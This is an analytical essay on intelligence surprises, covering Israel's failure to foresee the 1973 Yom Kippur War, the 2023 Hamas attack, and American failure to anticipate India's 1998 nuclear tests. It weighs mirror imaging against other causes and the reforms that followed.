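In late 1972 Sadat stopped waiting for weapons that Moscow was slow to deliver and planned a limited war with what he had. His army would cross the canal under the cover of its anti-aircraft missiles and hold a strip a few miles deep, and the shock would force the great powers to reopen negotiations over Sinai. If the army stayed under that cover, it would have much less need to destroy Israel's air force on the ground. The Concept described what Egypt would need for a bigger war, which Sadat no longer intended to fight.

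Israel had some chance to notice that Sadat's thinking had changed. Brookings says that after April Marwan told the Mossad about the new strategy, including the planned advance of about five miles. Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, said he had passed this on, but Zeira denied it. Egypt also received Scuds in the summer of 1973, which met part of the original condition. Oren reports that intelligence officers argued over whether the missiles had arrived and who controlled them, and decided that Egypt probably could not use them yet.

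Shalev's briefing of 3 October shows how the mistake worked. The text of the Commission's report in the *Journal of Palestine Studies*, *Israel* (1974), quotes him as thinking war unlikely because there had been no change in the Arabs' own "assessment of the state of forces in Sinai". Shalev was trying to reason from the enemy's view of the military balance, as the textbooks advise, but he relied on a view that Sadat had abandoned about a year earlier. This is closer to an argument from precedent than to mirror imaging, and he could have corrected it by asking how old the evidence was.

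### What counted as winning

Israeli officials had also added their own inference to what Marwan told them. They believed that their superiority in the air and on the ground would doom any Arab offensive, and that the Arabs would therefore not attack for years. *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (Shlaim, 1976) describes a similar theory behind Israeli defence policy. Under this theory, the 1967 borders were so secure that an attack was bound to fail, and this would deter one.

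The added step is the best candidate for mirror imaging. Brookings' *The fog of certainty* lists mirror imaging among five mental traps of 1973 and argues that Israelis thought of victory in purely military terms. They assumed that the Arabs would count a war as won only if they took back the lost territories by force. But Sadat could succeed by holding some ground for a few days, if that brought in the superpowers. In the terms of the earlier cost-benefit example, the Israelis estimated p, the chance of success, using the wrong definition of success. They may also have overestimated S, the value to Sadat of doing nothing. An army officer had led troops into a Cairo mosque in October 1972 to call for war, students were protesting, and many Egyptians expected Sadat to fall.

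But the evidence that Israelis were projecting is mostly retrospective. Nobody has produced an Israeli estimate from 1973 that argues from what Israel would do in Egypt's place. Accounts of the Concept also differ. In Oren's version, the Israelis understood that a limited campaign in Sinai would be enough for Sadat's purposes, and thought he wanted long-range weapons to keep the war limited by deterring Israel from bombing his cities. If Oren is right, they understood Sadat's political aim but were wrong to think he would wait for those weapons before attacking.

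Contempt is much better documented. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, later told the American ambassador that he had felt "utter contempt for the fighting qualities of the Arab armies". Zamir said, "We simply did not feel them capable of war." Shalev admitted that his department had thought Sadat weak and incompetent. These are stereotypes, like the American picture of Japan in 1941, and they lowered p regardless of Sadat's aims.

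### Kissinger's admission

The most famous admission of mirror imaging about the 1973 war came from an American, Henry Kissinger, who was secretary of state at the time. He wrote in his memoir *Years of Upheaval* that the American definition of rationality had left no serious room for "starting an un-winnable war to restore self-respect". Rezk (2017), in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur ‘intelligence failure’*, quotes the remark to dispute it.

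The intelligence agencies' own post-mortem of December 1973 tends to support Kissinger. *The Intelligence Community Post-Mortem Program, 1973-1975* (Shryock 1977), a memoir by an official who helped run the reviews, describes the reasoning that the post-mortem found: any rational man could see that an Arab attack would end in a disastrous Arab defeat, and Sadat and President Hafez al-Assad of Syria were rational, so they would not attack. The argument is logically valid, but it depends on the unstated premise that a rational leader never chooses a military defeat for some other gain.

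Penney (2012), a CIA historian, calls this the "rational actor" fallacy in *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, an introduction to the declassified papers. For example, in a bulletin included in those papers from the day the war began, the CIA wrote that an Egyptian attack made little sense at that point and that a "military adventure" would be suicidal for Assad.

Earlier in the year, however, American analysts had considered the kind of war that Sadat was planning. A national estimate of 17 May warned that he might be unable to resist fighting "in order to force the US hand". According to the estimate, if Egypt attacked, it would do so despite the military consequences, not in the hope of military gains. Two weeks later the State Department's intelligence bureau went further. In a memorandum later published by the National Security Archive (2013), the analyst Roger Merrick put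 the chance of war by autumn at better than even. He expected Sadat to start it to bring in the great powers, and he also foresaw an oil embargo. The post-mortem called his paper "a case of wisdom lost".

The CIA says in *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* that its analytical directorate never explored the possibility of a war for political ends. That may be true of the directorate, but the intelligence agencies had jointly explored it in May. They could imagine Sadat's reasoning, but by October they had stopped giving it much weight. Shryock considered this the biggest mystery of the affair.

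Rezk argues that British and American officials read Sadat's intentions very well but misjudged his army. In March 1973 the British defence attaché in Cairo thought Egypt could not mount a major operation with much hope of success. He still suggested that, if political pressure forced it to act, Egypt might cross the canal, advance about 12 kilometres and negotiate from there. Two years earlier Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had described a limited war meant to push Washington into action. But both governments had a very low opinion of Arab soldiers, who, according to a 1971 CIA handbook, lacked the physical and cultural qualities for effective service. When Sadat expelled some 15,000 Soviet advisers in July 1972, Western analysts concluded that he had given up the option of going to war.

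Her evidence is strong on why Sadat might fight, but weaker on whether he had decided to. In March, CIA analysts thought he still had diplomatic options. Her explanation is also incomplete, because a poor army should not deter a leader who goes to war without hoping to win. The analysts may have slipped back into treating a military defeat as decisive, which would support Kissinger's view, or they may have thought Egypt too weak for even a small success. A joint study by the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency in July 1973 favours the second explanation, since it stated flatly that the Egyptian army could not cross the canal in force. If that had been true, even Sadat's limited plan would have been hopeless.

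American analysts also deferred to the Israelis, who seemed the best judges of their own danger. A few weeks after the war, Ray Cline, who had signed Merrick's memorandum, said, "We were brainwashed by the Israelis who brainwashed themselves." Kissinger's admission is therefore a fair account of the reasoning in October, but it overstates how much the failure was due to limits on what Americans could understand.

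### Certainty, deception and the politicians

Some historians put more weight on the personalities of the men in charge. Uri Bar-Joseph, a scholar of the Israeli failure, and the psychologist Arie Kruglanski attribute much of it to a need for "cognitive closure", the wish to settle a question and leave it settled. The Agranat Commission had already described Zeira as an officer of outstanding intellect who was too ready to act as final arbiter. It also found no grounds for his absolute promise to warn the army of a full-scale war in time to call up the reserves, who made up four-fifths of its strength.

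Israel's handling of its "special means of collection" was a serious fault unrelated to mirror imaging. These were apparently battery-powered listening devices hidden inside Egypt, and part of Zeira's confidence rested on them. He testified that they were his insurance in case the analysts were wrong. Yet he was reluctant to risk exposing them, and his officers switched them on for only a few hours in the last days before the war. Ministers who knew of the devices were reassured by the absence of any alarming intercept.

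It is less certain that the devices would have saved Israel, because Egypt told so few of its own people about the attack. After the war, Israeli interrogators found that only four of 18 captured colonels had known on 4 October that war was coming, and that 95 per cent of the prisoners had learned of it on the morning of the attack. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* gives a similar figure from the Commission's declassified papers. Most Egyptian officers believed they were taking part in an exercise, so an eavesdropper might have heard many of them discussing it sincerely.

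The deception worked so well because it gave Zeira's officers the explanation they already preferred, but some information about the attack still leaked. In late September the CIA had reports of a Syrian plan to seize the Golan with at least four divisions, and of a joint operation with Egypt disguised as training. Marwan warned the Mossad again on 5 October, and Zamir flew to London to meet him. Early the next morning Zeira told the army to expect war at 6 p.m., but it began four hours earlier.

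Oren thinks the argument about the Concept excuses the wrong people. The Commission cleared Dayan because his military advisers had not recommended further precautions, and it praised Meir for mobilising the reserves on the last morning. It declined to judge ministers' parliamentary responsibility. The government had limited the Commission's inquiry to the run-up to the war and the first days of fighting, which left out Meir's diplomacy. JTA's *Behind the Headlines Agranat Report Seen as Whitewash of the Political Establishment* records that people were already making this complaint at the time. According to Oren, some members of the Commission later admitted that they had wanted to steady the government.

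He also argues that about 36 hours before the attack, Israel's leaders had begun to act on the suspicion that war was possible, regardless of what their intelligence officers told them. They still did not call up the reserves, because they believed the standing army could hold both fronts. A correct forecast a few days earlier might therefore have brought a smaller response than critics of the Concept suppose. The forecast still mattered, because the leaders might well have mobilised on 5 October if Zeira had told them that war was likely. Without that warning, the chief of staff also had less reason to press them. But Oren argues persuasively that faith in Israeli arms extended well beyond the intelligence branch. That faith also gave Meir little reason to offer Sadat the withdrawal from Sinai that might have made his war unnecessary.

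### Rival assessors and a devil's advocate

Before the war, only military intelligence had assessed what the Arabs would do. The Commission recommended that the Mossad and the foreign ministry build up their own analysis, and that the prime minister have an intelligence adviser. Zeira's successor, Shlomo Gazit, added a Review Department, better known as the devil's advocate, to argue against the prevailing judgment. The American post-mortem proposed something similar, and Shryock notes that this was the only recommendation that directly addressed analysts' preconceptions.

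Israel had dissenters in 1973. Zussia Keniezer, who ran the Jordan desk in military intelligence, listened in on King Hussein's meeting and concluded that war was coming with both Syria and Egypt. Shalev called him an alarmist. Intelligence officers in the navy and in the army's Northern Command were also worried, but their assessments never reached the top. A devil's advocate can help by giving such people a way to get their warnings to the top, and since the mid-1980s the head of the Review Department has reported directly to the director. Unlike the red teams that Kent distrusted, the unit does not have to imitate a foreign leader. But everyone knows it must disagree, so readers can discount a warning that they might have taken seriously from Keniezer.

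The early results were poor. In July 1974 the Greek military ruler, Dimitrios Ioannidis, backed a coup in Cyprus and provoked a Turkish invasion. American analysts had expected him to hold back. According to the post-mortem, they may have thought the risk irrational for him, the same reasoning as in 1973. In Lebanon in 1982, Israel had the rival assessors that the Commission had asked for, but military intelligence was reluctant to challenge the Mossad, which handled relations with the Christian Phalangist militia and had come to share its view of the country. The director of military intelligence did not warn forcefully that the militia might massacre Palestinians, as it did in the Sabra and Shatila camps.

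The Review Department still existed when Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the attack of 1973. Hamas broke through the border fence, killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages. In an inquiry published in February 2025, the Israeli army acknowledged that it had believed Hamas was deterred and wanted calm and economic relief more than a major war. The army had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass assault but judged it unrealistic. The night before the attack, officers noticed unusual activity in Gaza and found reasons to think it harmless.

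The captured plan, the low opinion of the enemy's ability and the trust that technology would give warning in time all had parallels in 1973. Like Agranat's commission, the army's investigators did not examine the politicians' decisions. But in 2023 Israel had no source like Marwan to warn it on the eve of the attack, and Hamas, unlike Sadat, was not fighting for a place in negotiations. Israeli intelligence had also taken the Concept from Egypt's own deliberations, whereas it inferred Hamas's priorities largely from how the group behaved. Hamas had stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, another Gaza group, in August 2022 and May 2023, and had bargained for work permits and money.

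That inference was more open to mirror imaging than anything Marwan had reported. It was easy to assume that Hamas, which was responsible for two million people, would put their livelihoods first, as an Israeli government would expect to do. Hamas had good reason to encourage this assumption. Its restraint was real evidence for it, but also helped Hamas conceal its intentions.

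## Why did the United States miss India's nuclear tests in May 1998?

India's new governing party had publicly stated what it meant to do about nuclear weapons, but American officials did not expect it to keep its word. India exploded nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. Karl Inderfurth, the State Department's senior official for South Asia, first heard of the tests from a CNN report, as he recalls in an interview published by ADST, an association that records diplomats' memories. Three weeks after the tests, the head of the official review described mirror imaging without using the term, saying that Americans had expected Indian politicians to behave as they did themselves.

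### Tests ordered and called off

India first tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, at Pokhran in the Thar Desert, and called it a peaceful explosion. That test also surprised Washington. For the next 24 years Indian scientists pressed for another test, and prime ministers refused, sometimes at the last moment. *Learning to Think the Unthinkable* (Fair, 2005) recounts that Indira Gandhi approved a test in 1982 or 1983 and changed her mind within a day, apparently without the Americans finding out.

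American satellites detected India's preparations for a nuclear test in late 1995. Burr (2013), who edited the declassified papers, describes analysts puzzling over cables at the site that seemed to change shape from one photograph to the next. The American ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed a satellite photograph to an aide of Prime Minister Narasimha Rao and warned that a test would backfire. In January 1996 the State Department's intelligence bureau judged a test unlikely. It reasoned that Rao wanted to avoid sanctions and continue his economic reforms, and that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare without letting them go ahead. The forecast was right, and it relied on evidence about Rao himself.

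The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, was much keener on nuclear weapons. Its leader, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, became prime minister in May 1996 and immediately authorised tests. He then suspended the order until he could win a vote of confidence, and his government fell within two weeks. American intelligence noticed activity at Pokhran but, according to Fair, did not detect that scientists had already put at least one nuclear explosive down a shaft. That August Vajpayee asked Wisner, "What if we start underground tests?" The embassy concluded that he would favour a test and that American arguments would not dissuade him.

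In its manifesto for the early 1998 election, the BJP promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", according to Best's report to Congress, *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (1998). Vajpayee took office on 19 March at the head of a fragile coalition. By Fair's account, he decided on 8 April to test. Six days later he told a visiting American envoy, Bill Richardson, that there was no need to worry. He planned a strategic review, which observers expected to take years. The home minister, L. K. Advani, assured Richardson that the party could tell "campaign rhetoric" from the demands of governing.

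According to *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006), the CIA's 13 April paper on India's new government barely mentioned the nuclear question and suggested that no change of policy was imminent. India announced three explosions on 11 May and two more on 13 May. Pakistan responded with its own tests on 28 May.

### Jeremiah's diagnosis

George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, gave David Jeremiah, a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ten days to review the failure. Jeremiah's report was still classified when Richelson wrote. The government released a list of the report's recommendations, and Jeremiah described his findings to reporters on 2 June 1998, warning that he had to leave out a good deal. Outsiders therefore cannot check his diagnosis against the estimates he read.

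Jeremiah told the reporters that intelligence officers and policymakers alike had assumed the BJP would "behave as we behave". They treated its manifesto like the promises a Western politician makes to get elected and drops once he sees how big the job is. They also asked why any government would give up economic advantages by testing. Jeremiah thought they should have asked what India's security and national pride seemed to require. The BJP also had a reason to hurry, since its previous government had lasted only 13 days.

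American officials assumed that India weighed trade, aid and American goodwill against security and national standing the same way they did. India could be fairly sure of producing an explosion, so p in the earlier cost-benefit example was close to 1 and the condition for testing reduces to G > S, where G is the gain from a test minus the cost of sanctions and S is the value of holding back. Officials underestimated G because they gave little weight to what a test would do for India's standing, and they overestimated S because they assumed that India valued what Washington was offering as much as they did.

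Fair's interviews with American officials in early 1999 support this part of the explanation. One State Department official still could not see why India would "jeopardize all of this that we were promising". Others thought a round of cabinet-level visits, begun in October 1997, had met India's demand for status. The Indian government was less impressed, partly because the visits brought little access to American technology. Cohen (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons and Conflict in South Asia*, adds that many Indians had come to see the economic cost of going nuclear as fairly minor.

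Officials discounted evidence that included the manifesto, Vajpayee's 1996 order and his question to Wisner. They also had warnings from people in the region. Pakistan's prime minister told Richardson's party in April that a BJP government was likely to be more "aggressive". A Defense Department official told Fair that Richard Celeste, Wisner's successor in Delhi, had warned that India might resume testing in perhaps a year.

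### Good reasons to doubt a manifesto

Disbelieving the manifesto was mirror imaging only if the disbelief came from American political habits and not from evidence about India. A fair amount of evidence about India supported the disbelief. Successive governments had come close to testing and then held back, most recently in October 1997, when Prime Minister Inder Kumar Gujral turned the scientists down. Richelson suggests that this record helped to convince analysts that the BJP would not test either. If so, the error came partly from reasoning by precedent. Fear of sanctions had also influenced Rao, and Advani had told the Americans outright that his party did not take its own rhetoric literally.

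The manifesto also left room for doubt. Inderfurth points out that the BJP never explicitly said it would test. Shortly before the tests, the head of the party's foreign policy cell suggested that India might simply declare itself a nuclear power, and Cohen says this seemed the most plausible step at the time. Inderfurth still calls the surprise a policy failure as well as an intelligence failure, because the manifesto and the party's history should have been warning enough.

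The BJP was giving up much of its programme to keep its coalition partners. An analyst who saw it drop promises on Kashmir and religious sites could reasonably have expected it to drop its promise on nuclear weapons too. Cohen reports that after the tests the former congressman Stephen Solarz and others read the situation the opposite way, arguing that Vajpayee had to show his supporters he could deliver at least one major promise, and that the bomb was the only one left.

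*From Existential to Minimum Deterrence* (Kampani, 1998) makes the fullest case that domestic politics explains India's decision to test. Vajpayee's letter to Clinton cited the threat from China and Chinese help to Pakistan. Kampani counters that India had secretly possessed usable nuclear weapons since about 1990 and that its relations with China had been improving. He attributes the tests to the BJP's ideology, its hope of winning a majority, a lobby of strategists who equated nuclear weapons with great-power status, and a nuclear establishment that needed a success. The scientists had promised 10,000 megawatts of nuclear electricity by 1980 but were producing only 1,800 nearly two decades later. Polls taken just after the tests showed more than 90 per cent of Indians in favour. The Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* is more cautious, reporting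 a common view that domestic politics explained at least the timing.

If Kampani is even partly right, Jeremiah's point about manifestos needs revising. Western politics has familiar examples of weak coalition leaders who keep their most popular promise early to please their party and prepare for the next election. Americans who had thought harder about what they would do in Vajpayee's position might have predicted the test. The mistake about the economic benefits is a clearer case of projection.

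### One analyst and a hidden test site

Jeremiah also blamed the way the agencies worked. They had one analyst regularly assigned to the task. They gave priority to rogue states and the needs of commanders with troops in the field, so India got less coverage. The agencies cooperated but did not coordinate what they collected, and they had few human sources. They also took far more satellite pictures than they had people to examine, which left "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor". Burr says the imagery could have given early warning of the tests, but nobody analysed it in time.

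India had also learned from its exposure in 1995, when the photograph Wisner displayed revealed what American analysts looked for. *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) describes the precautions India took three years later. Crews worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual parking places by dawn. They hid the shafts under netting and the cables under sand and vegetation. Scientists travelled in small groups under false names and wore army fatigues at the site. Very few people in the government knew of the plan, so some officials who reassured Washington may have believed what they said.

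Clark adds that India exaggerated its preparations for a minor missile test on the east coast, more than a thousand miles away, to divert the satellites. His source is an Indian newspaper story from the week of the tests. Jeremiah, who had access to the classified record, put little faith in that story, and his view deserves more weight.

Jeremiah was asked how much of the surprise was an American failure and how much an Indian success, and he answered, "About equal." For his review, he put ten analysts and three assistants on the problem for about five days, when everyone already knew where and when the explosions had occurred. Even then they could only begin to piece together signs that something might be under way, because there had been similar activity at Pokhran for most of the decade.

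Secrecy and overwork explain why nobody saw the final preparations, but the agencies' expectations also affected how often they looked, as with the U-2 flights over Cuba. They watched Pokhran regularly but not constantly. Jeremiah said that they could have looked harder once the BJP came to power, even at the expense of other targets.

### Should the test have been a surprise?

Fair argues that the tests should have been at most a tactical surprise. Washington might have missed the date, but it should have known that a test was likely. She puts less weight on the BJP than on a change in how Indians saw their alternatives. The 1974 device had not given India a reliable weapon, and its scientists knew they would need to test again. There was no hurry while they could test whenever they liked. Then the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely in 1995, and a treaty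 banning all nuclear tests followed in 1996. Many Indians believed that the ban would end their chance to test in September 1999. They also expected sanctions to hurt more as the economy opened. Waiting therefore looked worse each year, and Fair thinks that a government led by another party might have tested too.

The American officials she interviewed knew that the treaties had alarmed India, but all of them played this down. They trusted their mixture of penalties and rewards, especially after it had worked on Rao. Some weapons specialists also misread India's scientists. In July 1996 an official reported that specialists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, believed India's technical community was not pushing for a test, because it knew its designs were inadequate and feared a damaging failure. Indian scientists instead saw that weakness as a reason to test, and Burr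 says that Livermore's view contributed to the surprise in 1998.

Fair's argument is persuasive about the direction of Indian thinking, and at least one observer had written in 1996 that India felt under pressure to test before the ban took effect. But Fair made her argument knowing the outcome. India had faced the same pressures in 1995, 1996 and 1997, and an analyst who forecast a test in each of those years would have been wrong every time. Expecting a test eventually would still have been useful if it had led the agencies to assign a second analyst.

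The missed test of 1974 points to a more mundane explanation. The Intelligence Community Staff's *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974) blamed the low priority given to India and poor communication between analysts and collectors. Analysts may also have failed to communicate with one another, each assuming that someone else was mainly responsible for producing hard evidence of India's intentions. They had studied India's capabilities more than its intentions, and had requested satellite photographs but did not have them examined. According to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), the State Department's intelligence bureau had warned in 1972 that India could prepare a test undetected.

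Richelson calls the official explanations of the 1974 and 1998 failures "strikingly similar". On this evidence, neglect and poor coordination were enough to cause a surprise without mirror imaging, though much of the 1974 review is still secret. But in 1974 India had never tested a nuclear device, and no governing party had promised nuclear weapons. By 1998 officials had to discount far more evidence of India's intent, and neglect alone does not explain the confidence of those Fair interviewed.

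Jeremiah doubted that a warning would have stopped the tests, although he thought American protests had probably averted a test in 1995–96. Many of Fair's interviewees agreed. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists disagreed, arguing in *A Major Intelligence Failure* that earlier warnings had discouraged testing and might have done so again. Jeremiah's view seems more likely, because Vajpayee, unlike Rao, was not ambivalent about testing. Warning could have been more useful in Pakistan. Fair found that Washington had no plan for managing the Pakistani response. The American ambassador there, Thomas Simons, recalls delivering a package of incentives on the morning the government met to decide on its response. He thought it had probably already made up its mind.

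### Outside experts and contrarians

Jeremiah recommended bringing in outside specialists more systematically, possibly including Indians and people who had lived in India, to counter the "everybody thinks like us" mindset. He also wanted experts in the process of analysis to help at major transitions, such as the BJP's victory, and people who would draw a different conclusion from the same evidence and test it. His other proposals concerned how satellites and staff were allocated and the authority to coordinate the agencies.

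Outside experts would have helped only if the agencies had chosen the right ones. Best quotes a respected scholar, Marshall Bouton, who wrote after the election that the BJP was unlikely to antagonise the United States by "going openly nuclear". Jeremiah said that several other governments had not expected a test either. Specialists in Indian politics might have known how much the party needed a success, but they also knew how often Indian governments had held back from testing.

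The case for contrarian analysis has a similar weakness. Jeremiah predicted that CIA analysts would say they had done "precisely that" and still reached the previous decade's answer. Rediff, summarising a *New York Times* story, reports that Robert Vickers, the national intelligence officer for warning, had supervised a debate among experts in February 1998 on whether India would test. His job, much like that of Israel's devil's advocate unit, was to argue against conventional wisdom. But the debate took place before the BJP won, so following Jeremiah's advice to bring in fresh eyes at a transition would have meant reopening the question in March.

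The agencies took up at least some of his advice. In *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet* (1998), Tenet accepted every recommendation and told Joan Dempsey, his new deputy for community management, to plan how to carry them out. According to the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), he also called for an institutionalised system of contrary views. That summer the CIA planned to use panels of outside experts more. It called them "red teams", although their task was to challenge analysts' assumptions, not to act as the adversary.

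Two years later, the National Intelligence Production Board's *Strategic Investment Plan for Intelligence Community Analysis* (2000) aimed to increase the number of outside experts in the National Intelligence Council's outreach programme by one-third, and gave the warning staff a leading role in alternative analysis. It also acknowledged that some agencies used outside experts much more than others, and that the number of analysts had fallen sharply since 1990.

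There is less evidence that any of this changed the judgments analysts reached. A later paper from the CIA's Sherman Kent Center found that they used alternative analysis only sporadically, usually as an extra after the main work was done. The paper argued that the method suited discrete questions, such as whether a country would acquire the bomb, better than diffuse threats like terrorism. Whether India would test was a very discrete question. After the failure over Iraq's supposed weapons, the WMD Commission listed Jeremiah's report among several that had identified many of the same obstacles to good analysis "again and again".
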